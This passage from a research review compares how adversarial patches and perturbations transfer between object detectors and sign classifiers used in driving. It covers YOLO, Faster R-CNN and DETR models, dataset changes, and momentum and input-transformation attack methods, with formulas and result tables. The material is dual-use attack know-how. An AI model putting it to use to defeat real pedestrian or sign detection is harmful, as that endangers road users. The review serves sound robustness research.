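The transformer, RT-DETRv2, was easier to fool than one new YOLO and harder to fool than the other, so these results don't suggest that switching to a transformer offers much protection. Surrogates from the target's own family again had little advantage. SSD and Faster R-CNN were the best surrogates against YOLOv8, ahead of all six versions of YOLO. The researchers did not report results for noise patches on these targets, so it isn't clear how much the adversarial patterns contributed. They also made no patches on RT-DETRv2, so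 transfer from the transformer to the other detectors remains untested.

### Roadside cameras and a stronger family effect

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) attacked pedestrian detectors that view a road from above, using a clothing texture that covers about 85% of the body. They optimised the texture on flat INRIA photographs and on 3D models of walking people rendered into footage from roadside cameras. The surrogates and targets were YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a version of DETR in which each query attends to a few selected points of the image. All were trained on COCO.

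| Transfer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5 to YOLOv2 | 87.1% |
| YOLO versions to Faster R-CNN | 3.8% to 29.9% |
| YOLO versions to Deformable DETR | 16.2% to 61.9% |
| Deformable DETR to YOLO versions | 74.1% to 74.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the patches mainly exploit features specific to a family of detectors. They attribute the weak transfer between families to differences in detection heads and training objectives, but did not vary either one separately.

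*SwitchPatch* (2025) also found better transfer within the YOLO family. In this attack, a separate trigger in the scene switches on the patch's hiding effect. In one scenario, patches made on YOLOv3 succeeded 50.0% of the time against YOLOv5 but only 26.1% against EfficientDet, another convolutional detector. Patches made on YOLOv5 succeeded 46.9% of the time against YOLOv3 and 30.9% against EfficientDet. Because EfficientDet was the only detector from outside the YOLO family, the experiment can't show whether YOLO patches are specific to YOLO or EfficientDet is hard to fool. Testing patches made on EfficientDet and other non-YOLO detectors, as in Cao's matrix, would help separate these explanations.

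Huang and colleagues also tested their YOLOv2 texture on small versions of three newer detectors. YOLOv8 still found 64% of the pedestrians and YOLOv10 found 67%, but YOLOv12 found 92%. Against six of seven earlier patches, all three detectors found at least 92%. YOLOv10 does not use non-maximum suppression, so the attack does not depend on disrupting that step. YOLOv12 relies more on attention, which might explain its resistance, but it also differs from the other two in other ways.

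The detector with the most different design was Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras and successive frames to locate objects in three dimensions. On a small part of nuScenes, it failed on 36.0% of objects without an attack. The new texture raised this to 65.8%, while T-SEA barely changed it, at 36.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute their texture's effect to its consistency from frame to frame, which they had trained for. But AdvTshirt, an older clothing patch without that training, reached 64.6%, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

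### The disagreement over Faster R-CNN

Cao's YOLO patches had an ASR of 31% to 42% against Faster R-CNN, and Huang's had 4% to 30%. Much of this gap also appears with control patches of random noise, which made Faster R-CNN miss 17% of people in Cao's images but only 6% in Huang's. Cao's driving images contain many small, distant pedestrians, who are probably easier to miss with any patch than the single rendered person near the camera in Huang's images.

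Both teams also tested the same attack, T-SEA with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, so their results for it can be compared directly.

| T-SEA patch from YOLOv2, tested on Faster R-CNN | Cao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with the T-SEA patch | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| ASR with a random noise patch | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| Difference | 15.4 points | 16.6 points |

After the control is subtracted, the two studies agree closely, including on their best YOLO patches, which scored about 25 points above noise in Cao's study and 24 in Huang's. But Cao's worst YOLO patch still beat noise by 14 points, while Huang's worst, at 3.8%, did no better than plain white clothing, at 5.5%.

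The same result can also count as a success or a failure depending on the measure. In Cao's study, the T-SEA patch in the table barely beat noise when measured by PASR. Requiring more box overlap makes attacks look more successful. In Huang's tests, the ASR of a plain white patch against Faster R-CNN rose from 5.5% to 72.3% when the required IoU went from 0.5 to 0.9. Few boxes are accurate enough to pass at 0.9, even when the detector has clearly found the person.

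Viewpoint and rendering could explain some of the remaining difference. Cao's team pasted a flat, upright patch onto each person, which is an easy case for the attacker. In Huang's renderings, the cloth bends, limbs hide parts of it, and the camera looks down at an angle. A pattern that depends on fine details of the surrogate may work when pasted flat but fail in these renderings. Neither team tested the other's patches under both conditions, so this is a guess.

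Two results in Huang's paper also contradict each other. In its transfer matrix, no YOLO surrogate gives a success rate above 29.9% against Faster R-CNN, but in its comparison with earlier attacks, the new texture made on YOLOv2 reaches 79.2%. The paper does not explain the difference. A change in test set size seems an unlikely reason, because both figures match whole numbers of successes out of 525 images (157 and 416). Until someone resolves this, the low figures are weak evidence that two-stage detectors resist patches made on one-stage detectors.

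Further evidence comes from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which tested patches between eight detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. The row and column labels in its results contradict the text about which detectors were targets. The text is more plausible, because the labels would mean that a patch made on YOLOv2 reduces seven other detectors almost to zero, far below what their own patches achieve on most of them. Following the text, YOLO patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on INRIA from 100 to between 32 and 44, compared with 28 for its own patch. (The score starts at 100 because the evaluation treats the detector's clean output as correct.)

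Measuring with mAP makes the TriPatch attack look especially effective, because mAP penalises misplaced boxes and TriPatch deliberately pushes predicted boxes away from the person as well as lowering their confidence. The apparently strong transfer between one-stage and two-stage detectors may therefore be overstated. The matrix also includes no noise patches.

### Why transfer is stronger in one direction

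Attacks often transfer better in one direction between two detectors than in the other. In Cao's matrix, patches made on SSD succeed against YOLOv3-tiny in 72% of images, while patches made on YOLOv3-tiny succeed against SSD in 42%. Huang and colleagues found a similar imbalance between Deformable DETR and the YOLO detectors, which they attribute partly to mismatched architectures. But a mismatch is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the imbalance.

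The separate results for surrogates and targets can explain why patches transfer better from SSD to YOLOv3-tiny than in the opposite direction, without any special relationship between the two detectors. SSD patches work well on almost every target, and YOLOv3-tiny is easy to fool. In the opposite direction, YOLOv3-tiny patches are about average and SSD is harder to fool. Deformable DETR may likewise be a good surrogate and a difficult target. Patches strong enough to fool it may then work easily on YOLO, as may have happened with the sign classifier GTSRB-CNN.

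Both of these strong surrogates also lack a separate objectness score, so patches made on them have to lower the "person" score, which every detector in these studies computes in some form. Patches made on YOLO can lower objectness instead. This difference would be consistent with the imbalance in transfer, but two surrogates are very little evidence, and nobody has tested the idea by attacking the same YOLO model through each score separately.

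### Perturbations across the whole image

Some researchers change pixels throughout the image instead of adding a patch. This is useful for comparing architectures because it avoids complications such as patch size and position.

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR and tested the images on the other versions and on Faster R-CNN. They used COCO and also KITTI, for which they retrained all the detectors. Their transfer rate is a ratio of losses in average precision (AP):

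transfer rate = (target's clean AP − target's AP under attack) / (surrogate's clean AP − surrogate's AP under attack)

The table gives the rates for images made on DETR-R50, whose first stage is the convolutional network ResNet-50. A rate of 100% means the target lost as many points as the surrogate. DETR-R101 uses the deeper ResNet-101. The C&W attack searches for a small perturbation that still causes the error.

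| Attack on DETR-R50 | To DETR-R101, COCO | To Faster R-CNN, COCO | To DETR-R101, KITTI | To Faster R-CNN, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 72% | 67% | 74% | 84% |
| Iterated gradient attack (PGD) | 106% | 55% | 96% | 78% |
| C&W | 90% | 67% | 88% | 72% |

Nazeri and colleagues describe transfer within the DETR family as strong and transfer to Faster R-CNN as limited. This is fair for the iterated attack, though Faster R-CNN still lost at least half as much as the surrogate. They also suggest that the one-step attack transfers best between architectures, which is true only of the transfer rate, the target's loss divided by the surrogate's. On COCO, the one-step attack lowered the score of the surrogate, DETR-R50, by 12.7 points and that of Faster R-CNN by about 8.5, while the iterated attack lowered them by 32.5 and about 17.8. The iterated attack did twice as much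 damage to Faster R-CNN, but its transfer rate was lower because the surrogate's loss grew by a larger factor.

The higher rates on KITTI need similar care because Faster R-CNN started with an average precision of 55.3 there, against 37.8 for DETR-R50, and so had more points to lose. Under the iterated attack, Faster R-CNN lost about 47% of its clean score and DETR-R50 lost 88%. Faster R-CNN's relative loss was therefore a little over half of DETR-R50's, rather than the 78% in the table. Nazeri and colleagues did not craft any examples on Faster R-CNN, so their experiment can't show whether attacks transfer equally well in the other direction.

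Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) tested transfer in both directions between more detector families in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*. Their attack follows the gradient of the detector's full loss and changes only pixels inside the predicted boxes. The targets included five sizes of YOLOv8 from "n" (smallest) to "x" (largest), Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet (a one-stage detector) and a detector built on Swin-T, a vision transformer. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each target lost on COCO.

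| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 100% | 26% | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| YOLOv8x | 94% | 100% | 81% | 84% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85% | 65% | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 55% | 92% | 99% | 51% |
| Swin-T | 88% | 64% | 59% | 62% | 100% |

Attacks can transfer poorly even between detectors with the same basic design. Adversarial images made on the smallest YOLOv8 model lowered the score of the largest, YOLOv8x, by only 26%, less than images made on any of the three detectors outside the YOLOv8 family did.

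Pham and colleagues conclude that large models produce perturbations that generalise better, but the apparent advantage of YOLOv8x may come largely from a bigger perturbation. Their attack can keep adding noise until the surrogate detects nothing, and large models need more noise. In one example, the similarity between the original and altered images was 0.9996 for YOLOv8n and 0.9436 for YOLOv8x, where 1 means identical. Comparisons between transfer directions have the same problem, because each direction uses a different amount of noise.

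Comparisons along a row are safer because every target there receives the same images. Images made on Faster R-CNN lower RetinaNet's score by 97% but the Swin-T detector's by only 61%. RetinaNet is not much more fragile in general, since images made on YOLOv8x lower its score by 84% and Swin-T's by 74%. Faster R-CNN is usually classed as a two-stage detector and RetinaNet as a one-stage detector, but both use ResNet-50 to extract features from the image.

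### Which differences in design matter?

The strongest evidence about what causes attacks to transfer between detectors concerns the backbone, the network that turns the image into features. A detector's head then turns those features into boxes and classes. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) compared detectors with two convolutional backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. Attacks transferred more easily between different heads on the same backbone than between different backbones. The heads included those of Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR, so a shared backbone helped even when only one of the two detectors was a transformer detector.

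This experiment comes closest to isolating a cause because it varied the backbone and the head separately. However, all its detectors had been trained on adversarial examples, which changes the features they rely on. Ordinary detectors might behave differently, although the results for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are consistent with this experiment's. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) also reports that attacks transfer more easily between detectors with the same backbone.

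Other experiments changed several parts of the detector at once. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), attacks transferred between Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, a closely related model that also outlines each object, when both used a ResNet-50 backbone. They did not transfer between Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and Mask2Former with a Swin-T backbone. Mask2Former also has a different head, so the result doesn't show whether the backbone or the head caused the failure. The effects of the two parts are also hard to separate in the YOLO family, because older versions have similar backbones and heads.

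Attacks can transfer well between detectors with different backbones. SSD traditionally uses VGG-16, an old network unlike the backbones of the YOLO detectors, yet it was the best surrogate in Cao's matrix. Targets that share a backbone can also differ in vulnerability. In Huang's study, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR both used ResNet-50, but the best YOLO patch reached only 30% against Faster R-CNN and 62% against Deformable DETR. If those figures are sound, the parts of the detector after the backbone also matter.

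Those later parts differ in several ways, and researchers have not yet separated the effects of each difference. Many detectors predict boxes by adjusting preset shapes called anchors, while others predict them directly. No experiment here changed only the use of anchors. YOLOv8 and YOLO11 both don't use anchors but differed by about 10 points in Cao's tests, so the absence of anchors alone doesn't determine how easily a detector is fooled.

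The role of attention in transfer is also hard to assess. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) changes the image so that a transformer detector attends to the wrong places. Its perturbations transferred in both directions between two transformer detectors, DETR and DINO, and transferred better than earlier attacks. This suggests that attention is a useful target, but both detectors used a ResNet-50 backbone, which may have contributed to the transfer. The paper also states that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. In Cao's tests, however, patches designed for convolutional detectors worked about as well against RT-DETRv2, a transformer, as against Faster R-CNN.

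The training loss could affect transfer because it determines which errors a detector learns to avoid. DETR's loss, for example, penalises duplicate boxes. Huang and colleagues name training objectives as a cause of weak transfer, but to test this they would need to train the same network with two different losses.

The attacker's loss has a clearer effect. Cao's team replaced T-SEA's loss with one that multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap with the person, and added padding to some training images to make people relatively smaller. PASR rose from 26.0% to 47.5% with the same surrogate (YOLOv2) and target (Faster R-CNN). The weak transfer between these two detectors was therefore not due to their architectures alone. Because the comparison changed the loss and the padding together, the improvement may not be due entirely to the loss.

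*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) suggests how to separate the causes of transfer more cleanly. It builds a set of image classifiers that vary systematically in backbone, architectural family, pretraining and training data, then tests 2,000 manipulated images across every pair in both directions. A similar study of driving detectors would also need to vary heads, anchors and losses, while keeping the perturbation budget and test images the same.

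## Do attacks carry over to other datasets?

Patches made with ordinary photographs often work on street scenes, and some perturbations fool classifiers trained on entirely different pictures. But how well an attack carries over depends on what has changed, and researchers use "cross-dataset transfer" for at least four different changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
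| The test images | The target model | A patch made with INRIA photographs, tested on KITTI street scenes |
| The resolution, the camera or the size of the object | The target model | A patch made for people close to the camera, tested on distant pedestrians |
| The training data | The task, and usually the labels | An example made on a model trained on one collection of photographs, tested on a model trained on another |
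| The label set or the design of the signs | Only the general task | An example made on an American sign classifier, tested on a German one |

One experiment can combine several of these changes. Moving a patch from INRIA to KITTI, for example, changes the backgrounds, widens the image and makes the pedestrians smaller. Researchers have tested new images and smaller pedestrians directly on driving data, but the evidence on training data comes mostly from general photographs. Evidence is scarcest for national sign sets. Sitawarin, Ji, Irshad and their colleagues, for example, all trained the surrogate and the target on the same sign dataset.

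### New test images

Cao and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on driving data, applying their INRIA patches to seven sets of much wider images. The table gives results for patches made on YOLOv2, averaged over the seven other detectors in the main comparison. P3A is T-SEA with the team's new loss and padding.

| Test images | Average width (pixels) | PASR, T-SEA | PASR, P3A | ASR, T-SEA | mAP, T-SEA |
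|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 631 | 24.5% | 27.5% | 53.4% | 31.6 |
| COCO | 574 | 31.0% | 32.0% | 52.2% | 35.8 |
| KITTI | 1,234 | 28.6% | 37.6% | 31.1% | 64.0 |
| BDD100K | 1,280 | 47.0% | 58.8% | 49.6% | 40.4 |
| nuScenes | 1,600 | 39.6% | 53.4% | 46.1% | 44.5 |
| A2D2 | 1,920 | 34.4% | 45.0% | 36.0% | 55.7 |
| Average of all seven driving sets | | 35.9% | 47.7% | 40.0% | 52.2 |

The T-SEA patch is more effective on every driving dataset than on INRIA, the dataset it came from, when measured by PASR, but less effective on all of them when measured by ASR and mAP. PASR favours the attacker in crowded images, so its rise from 24.5% on INRIA to 47.0% on BDD100K doesn't mean that the patch hides a larger share of the people it is pasted on. The share of people without a properly matched box fell slightly, from 53.4% to 49.6%.

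The choice of images within a dataset can matter nearly as much as the choice of dataset. Cao's team also tested 194 images that they describe as a subset of their 1,689 BDD100K images. The same patch had a PASR of 32.8% on the subset and 47.0% on the full set, a gap of 14 points, compared with 19 points between the easiest and hardest of the seven driving sets.

Two comparisons would make these results easier to interpret. The first is a noise patch tested on each dataset separately, since Cao and colleagues report noise results only as averages over eight datasets. The second is a patch trained on driving images. Without it, the experiment shows that INRIA patches work on driving images, but not how much effectiveness they lose from the change of dataset. Cao and colleagues decided against training one because an A2D2 image has about 46 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image, and because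 a patch might overfit to the similar scenes in a driving dataset. These are sensible reasons for an attacker with limited computing power.

*BadPart* (2024) made this comparison for networks that predict a number for every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Patches built with nuScenes images worked about as well against models trained on KITTI as patches built with KITTI images. However, BadPart queries the target model while building the patch, so the target's responses, which an attack built only on a surrogate doesn't have, may make up for the unfamiliar images.

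*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also found that the images used for crafting made little difference, and that the choice of surrogate models mattered more. It attacked CLIP models, which match pictures with written descriptions, by adding one fixed pattern to every image. The attack's success rate averaged 69.2% when the pattern was crafted on ImageNet photographs and 65.4% when it was crafted on COCO. On GTSRB traffic signs, the rates were 89.3% and 82.4%, although neither ImageNet nor COCO focuses on traffic signs.

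Other patch studies tested new images, but these were still everyday photographs. *BadPatch* (2024) tested patches made on YOLOv4 on 729 images from COCO, 569 from another collection of pictures of people, and 1,000 high-resolution pictures from the internet. Its own patches improved on T-SEA's success rate by 17.5% on average. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, mAP under attack is lower on COCO than on INRIA for 55 of the 64 pairs of detectors, which suggests that attacks were generally stronger on COCO. The paper nevertheless describes attacks as generally stronger on INRIA and attributes this to INRIA's simpler backgrounds. It is unclear whether the COCO and INRIA results come from the same patches, so they may not measure the effect of changing the dataset.

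### How many pixels does a patch get?

Pedestrians in driving images are often small, which leaves a patch very little room. The height of an object in the image is roughly

height in pixels = f × real height / distance

where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera with an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 65 degrees, f is about 1,250. Suppose that a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall wears a patch the size of an A4 sheet. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. Huang and colleagues, for example, used an input of 416 by 416 pixels, so the last column assumes that the detector shrinks the image to a width of 416.

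| Distance | Height of pedestrian in the camera image | Pixels in the patch, camera image | Pixels in the patch, detector input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 438 pixels | 3,900 | 260 |
| 10 m | 219 pixels | 970 | 66 |
| 20 m | 109 pixels | 240 | 16 |
| 40 m | 55 pixels | 61 | 4 |

At 40 metres, the patch covers about four pixels of the detector's input. This is too few to preserve a detailed pattern, so the patch becomes little more than a coloured spot on the pedestrian's chest. But the pedestrian is only 14 pixels tall in the input, and the detector's confidence may be so low that a coloured spot is enough to prevent detection. These two effects work in opposite directions, which is a good reason to test a noise patch on each dataset.

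The example also shows that resolution matters less than the share of the image a person fills. A camera with the same view and twice as many pixels across would still leave about four pixels after shrinking. This may be why the T-SEA results don't follow resolution. A2D2 has the largest images of the seven datasets, but patches from each of the eight surrogates worked least well on KITTI, which has the narrowest. A detector with a larger input would keep more of the pattern.

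### Scale-preserving padding

To imitate distant pedestrians while training the patch, Cao and colleagues add a border to a training photograph with a probability of 0.5, making it 1,920 by 1,920 pixels. This is called "scale-preserving padding" because people in the photograph keep their size in pixels. A person 400 pixels tall in a photograph 647 pixels high stays 400 pixels tall, but fills 21% of the image's height instead of 62%. If the detector then shrinks its input to 416 pixels, the person is about 87 pixels tall instead of 257, and the patch is smaller in the same proportion. Enlarging the photograph to 1,920 pixels would not have this effect, because the person would grow with it.

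The full method raised the average PASR on the driving sets by 11.8 points with YOLOv2 as the surrogate. The gains ranged from 4.8 to 13.0 points across all eight surrogates. Some of the improvement comes from the new loss.

To choose the padding probability, the team varied it from 0 to 1 without changing the loss, using patches made on Faster R-CNN. Transfer generally improved as they padded more of the images, then became erratic close to 1. This shows that padding helps. But we can't work out from these Faster R-CNN results how much of YOLOv2's 11.8 points came from the padding and how much from the loss. The team's other ablation, on YOLOv3, varied only the loss.

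If P3A works mainly by preparing the patch for small pedestrians, it should improve on T-SEA more on driving images than on ordinary photographs such as those in INRIA. Averaged over the eight surrogates, the gain in PASR is 8.6 points on the driving sets and 1.6 on INRIA, but the gain in ASR is 8.3 points on the driving sets and 11.4 on INRIA. P3A is the stronger attack by either measure, but only PASR suggests that it is particularly suited to driving data.

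### A camera above the road

A different viewpoint can change how attacks rank in effectiveness. Huang and colleagues put other teams' published patches on walking figures seen from roadside cameras. Cao's team had pasted several of the same patches flat onto people in COCO and driving images. Both teams tested on YOLOv2, the detector the patches were made for, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Patch | ASR, pasted flat (Cao and colleagues) | ASR, rendered from above (Huang and colleagues) |
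|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| AdvPatch | 21.9% | 52.6% |
| AdvTshirt | 23.3% | 50.5% |
| AdvTexture | 23.2% | 40.0% |
| T-SEA | 73.3% | 46.3% |

T-SEA was by far the strongest attack in Cao's images but came third of four in Huang's, even though the target in both was YOLOv2. The folded cloth and high camera plausibly explain its drop. The improvement in the older patches is more surprising, because a steep viewing angle should hurt them too. They may have covered more of each person in Huang's renderings, or the two teams may have used different trained copies of YOLOv2.

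### Surrogates trained on different data

An attacker usually doesn't have the images that a carmaker used for training. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* states that adversarial examples transfer even between models trained on different datasets, citing Szegedy and colleagues. But they trained their models on separate halves of the same collection of handwritten digits, which is a much smaller change than moving from one country's roads to another's.

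In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) tested a larger change, using classifiers trained on differently transformed copies of the same images, such as shifted, mirrored or rotated ones. They applied one classifier's transformation to an image, perturbed it, undid the transformation, and gave the result to the other classifiers, each of which applied its own transformation. Examples made with PGD transferred 59.7% of the time on average. Classifiers trained on images in different orientations could therefore still share weaknesses.

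Zhang and colleagues proposed that a difference in training data reduces transfer by making the two models' gradients less alike. They tested this with four ways of altering the CIFAR-10 training set:

- Cutout blanks out part of an image.
- Cutmix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels.
- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone but gives the wrong classes a small share of the label.

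The results support the proposal when the target model is trained normally. The gradients of a ResNet18 and a VGG16 had an average cosine similarity of 0.141 when both were trained on the unaltered data, but only 0.036 when the ResNet18 was trained with Cutmix instead. The success rate of attacks on the VGG16 with a budget of 8 levels out of 255 fell from 71.4% to 37.6% with the mildest version of Cutmix and to 15.7% with the strongest.

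Zhang's team also tested whether an attacker should match the surrogate's training data to the target's as closely as possible, by attacking VGG16 targets trained on altered data. In the table, "matched" surrogates were trained on data with the same alteration as the target's.

| Alteration of the target's training data | Cosine, ordinary surrogate | Cosine, matched surrogate | Transfer, ordinary surrogate | Transfer, matched surrogate |
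|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Cutmix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |

Matching raised gradient similarity in every row but improved transfer only for Cutout. With Mixup, similarity rose fourfold while the success rate fell by 15 points. One likely reason is that Mixup and Cutmix mostly made the CIFAR-10 models' loss more curved, which tends to weaken transfer. However, matched surrogates worked much better against targets trained on adversarial examples.

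These alterations only partly reproduce a real change of dataset. The models still learned the same ten classes from the same small pictures, whereas a classifier trained in another country learns from different objects, cameras and weather. The experiment does show that similar training data doesn't always help the attacker.

Some attacks transfer between datasets that differ much more. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trained a network on paintings, cartoons or medical images to generate perturbations. When added to ImageNet photographs, these perturbations fooled classifiers up to about 99% of the time while changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels. The training images were used to train the generator, not a surrogate classifier.

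*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) changed the surrogate's training data. Its surrogates were autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, so they needed no labels. Those trained on paintings produced perturbations that transferred particularly well to ImageNet classifiers, and the method also fooled the detector DETR. A surrogate can therefore be useful without being trained on the target's classes or on similar images. However, both studies spread faint noise over the whole image, so their results may not hold for a patch that covers part of a sign or a pedestrian.

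### Signs from another country

Transfer attacks typically assume that the surrogate and the target have the same list of labels, as *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) notes. National sign sets break this assumption. A targeted attack with the chosen label t succeeds on the target model if

argmaxᵢ f_t(x_adv)ᵢ = t

which is impossible if the target has no class t. Researchers can replace t with a counterpart m(t) from the target's list, but then the success rate depends on how they choose m.

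The stop sign altered to produce "speed limit 45" is hard to score on a classifier trained on GTSRB, which has no such class. If the classifier outputs "70", researchers could count the attack as a success, because 45 miles per hour is about 72 kilometres per hour, or as a failure, because the number is different. They could also leave the image out. All three choices are defensible, but they give different success rates.

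Untargeted transfer is easier to define, but only for signs that both classifiers read correctly before the attack. An American speed-limit sign is a white rectangle, while a German one is a white disc with a red ring. If a German classifier misreads the rectangle, that error can't be attributed to the attack. Warning signs also differ, and are usually yellow diamonds in the United States and triangles with a red border in Germany. Stop signs are the best candidates because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". China also uses the octagon, but with a Chinese character, so a perturbation that works by disrupting the letters might not carry over.

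The number of classes also affects targeted success rates. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) trained its classifiers on only the eight speed limits in GTSRB, so they can only mistake a sign for another speed limit. If mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the attacker's target label would account for 14% of them with eight classes and 2.4% with all 43. Targeted success rates from the two sets of classes are therefore not comparable, even though both sets come from GTSRB.

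Results on LISA can also depend on very few images. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested attacks on only 40 stop signs. Each sign changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between two attacks mean little.

*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) tested its attack on Google Street View pictures with a classifier trained on LISA. The images were unfamiliar, but the classifier still had American labels, so testing on pictures from elsewhere does not solve the problem of different sign sets.

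A direct test would need the same architecture trained separately on LISA and GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues already have eight such architectures, and both datasets include stop signs. Testing each GTSRB model on stop signs altered to fool its LISA counterpart, and vice versa, would change the training data while keeping the architecture fixed. The results might well differ by direction, since the LISA models were much easier to fool in the group's white-box tests.

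## Which surrogate models and optimisation methods raise transfer?

An attacker can try to improve transfer by changing the optimisation method or the surrogate. In experiments on image classifiers, a better surrogate often helps more than a better method. The evidence on detector patches is harder to interpret because new patches usually differ from older ones in several ways.

Gu and colleagues write most of the optimisation methods as variations on one problem:

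maximise E_T[ℓ(f_s(T(x + δ)), y)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here T is a random change to the image, such as resizing, and E_T is the average over many such changes. If T does not change the image, this is the ordinary attack on the surrogate. The methods differ in what T does, which loss ℓ they use, whether they alter the surrogate f_s, and how they turn gradients into steps.

### Momentum and averaging

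The basic iterated attack uses only the current gradient at each step. A momentum attack also uses the gradients from earlier steps:

g_(k+1) = μ · g_k + ∇ₓℓ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁

x_(k+1) = Clip{x_k + α · sign(g_(k+1))}

Dividing by ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, gives each step's gradient the same weight. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and with μ = 1 they don't fade at all. Momentum is supposed to carry the image past small peaks in the surrogate's loss that other models don't share.

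The gain from momentum can be modest. Zhang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images using an ordinary ResNet18 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding momentum raised the average success rate against four other networks from about 55% to 60%.

A simplified calculation shows how averaging gradients can improve gradient alignment. Suppose each surrogate gradient has three perpendicular parts. One part, of length a, points along the target's gradient. Another, of length c, is peculiar to the surrogate and always the same. The third, of length n, varies at random from one gradient to the next. The average of K gradients then has this alignment with the target's gradient:

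cos θ = a / √(a² + c² + n²/K)

Take the invented values a = 0.1, c² = 0.49 and n² = 0.5. A single gradient has a cosine of 0.10, and averaging on this surrogate can raise it to at most 0.14. With five surrogates whose surrogate-specific parts are unrelated, c² also shrinks by a factor of five, and the limit rises to 0.30. This example shows why methods that use one surrogate may reach a limit, and why adding near-copies of that surrogate may not help much.

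### Random transformations and blurred gradients

Random transformations of the image give the attacker more gradients to average. The Diverse Inputs Method (2019) randomly resizes and pads the image with probability p at each step. Gu and colleagues report that transfer improves as p rises, while white-box success falls only slightly. Zhang's team was already using momentum and a better surrogate, and adding this method raised the success rate from 81% to 83%.

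The Scale Invariance Method uses darker copies of the image, with all pixel values divided by 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a transformation hardly changes the surrogate's loss, the transformation and the surrogate together behave like a slightly different model. A single network can then approximate an ensemble, a set of surrogates attacked together.

The Translation Invariance Method looks for a perturbation that works wherever the image is shifted. Its inventors had noticed that different classifiers rely on different regions of an image, especially if they were trained on adversarial examples. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, but there is a shortcut. Shifting an image slightly tends to shift its gradient by the same amount, so averaging over small shifts is roughly equivalent to blurring one gradient:

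x_(k+1) = Clip{x_k + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓℓ)}

The operation W ∗ replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. This removes fine detail that may be specific to the surrogate and keeps coarser patterns that other models are more likely to share. Patch attacks often discourage fine detail too, using a "total variation" penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

### Flat maxima and internal features

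Some attacks look for a broad region of high loss instead of the highest single point:

maximise, over δ, the minimum of ℓ(f_s(x + δ + n), y) over ‖n‖ ≤ r

At each step, the attacker finds the small change n that weakens the example most, then uses the gradient at that weaker point to improve the perturbation δ. The target's loss surface won't match the surrogate's exactly, so an example on a narrow peak may miss the corresponding peak in the target, while one in the middle of a broad high-loss region is more likely to still fool the target.

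Feature-level attacks use the values h_s in one of the surrogate's intermediate layers:

maximise ‖h_s(x + δ) − h_s(x)‖² over δ

This loss has a gradient of zero when the perturbation δ is zero, so the attacker must start from a slightly altered image. The loss does not involve the surrogate's final layers, so the perturbation can't overfit to them. This should help most when the surrogate and target have similar backbones, since detectors with the same backbone seem to share more weaknesses.

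### Do newer methods beat older ones?

Fenaux and colleagues compared nine attacks with the same budgets, 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. In the first two results columns below, every attack used the same surrogate, a defended model of moderate robustness, against other defended models. In the last column, both surrogates and targets were ordinary models, and the surrogates varied between attacks. Each result is the increase in the targets' error rate, in percentage points.

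| Attack | Main idea | Defended, CIFAR-10 | Defended, ImageNet | Ordinary, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | Momentum, with gradients from nearby points | 17.2 | 8.1 | 33.9 |
| PGN | Flat maximum, found by penalising large gradients | 16.0 | 7.7 | 41.4 |
| Admix | Mixing in other images | 15.6 | 7.6 | 46.9 |
| AutoAttack | Strong white-box attack, not designed for transfer | 12.8 | 4.8 | 27.0 |
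| OPS | Varied random transformations | 10.1 | 6.8 | 43.7 |
| LGV | Many versions of one surrogate, made by further training | 6.4 | 2.5 | 38.9 |

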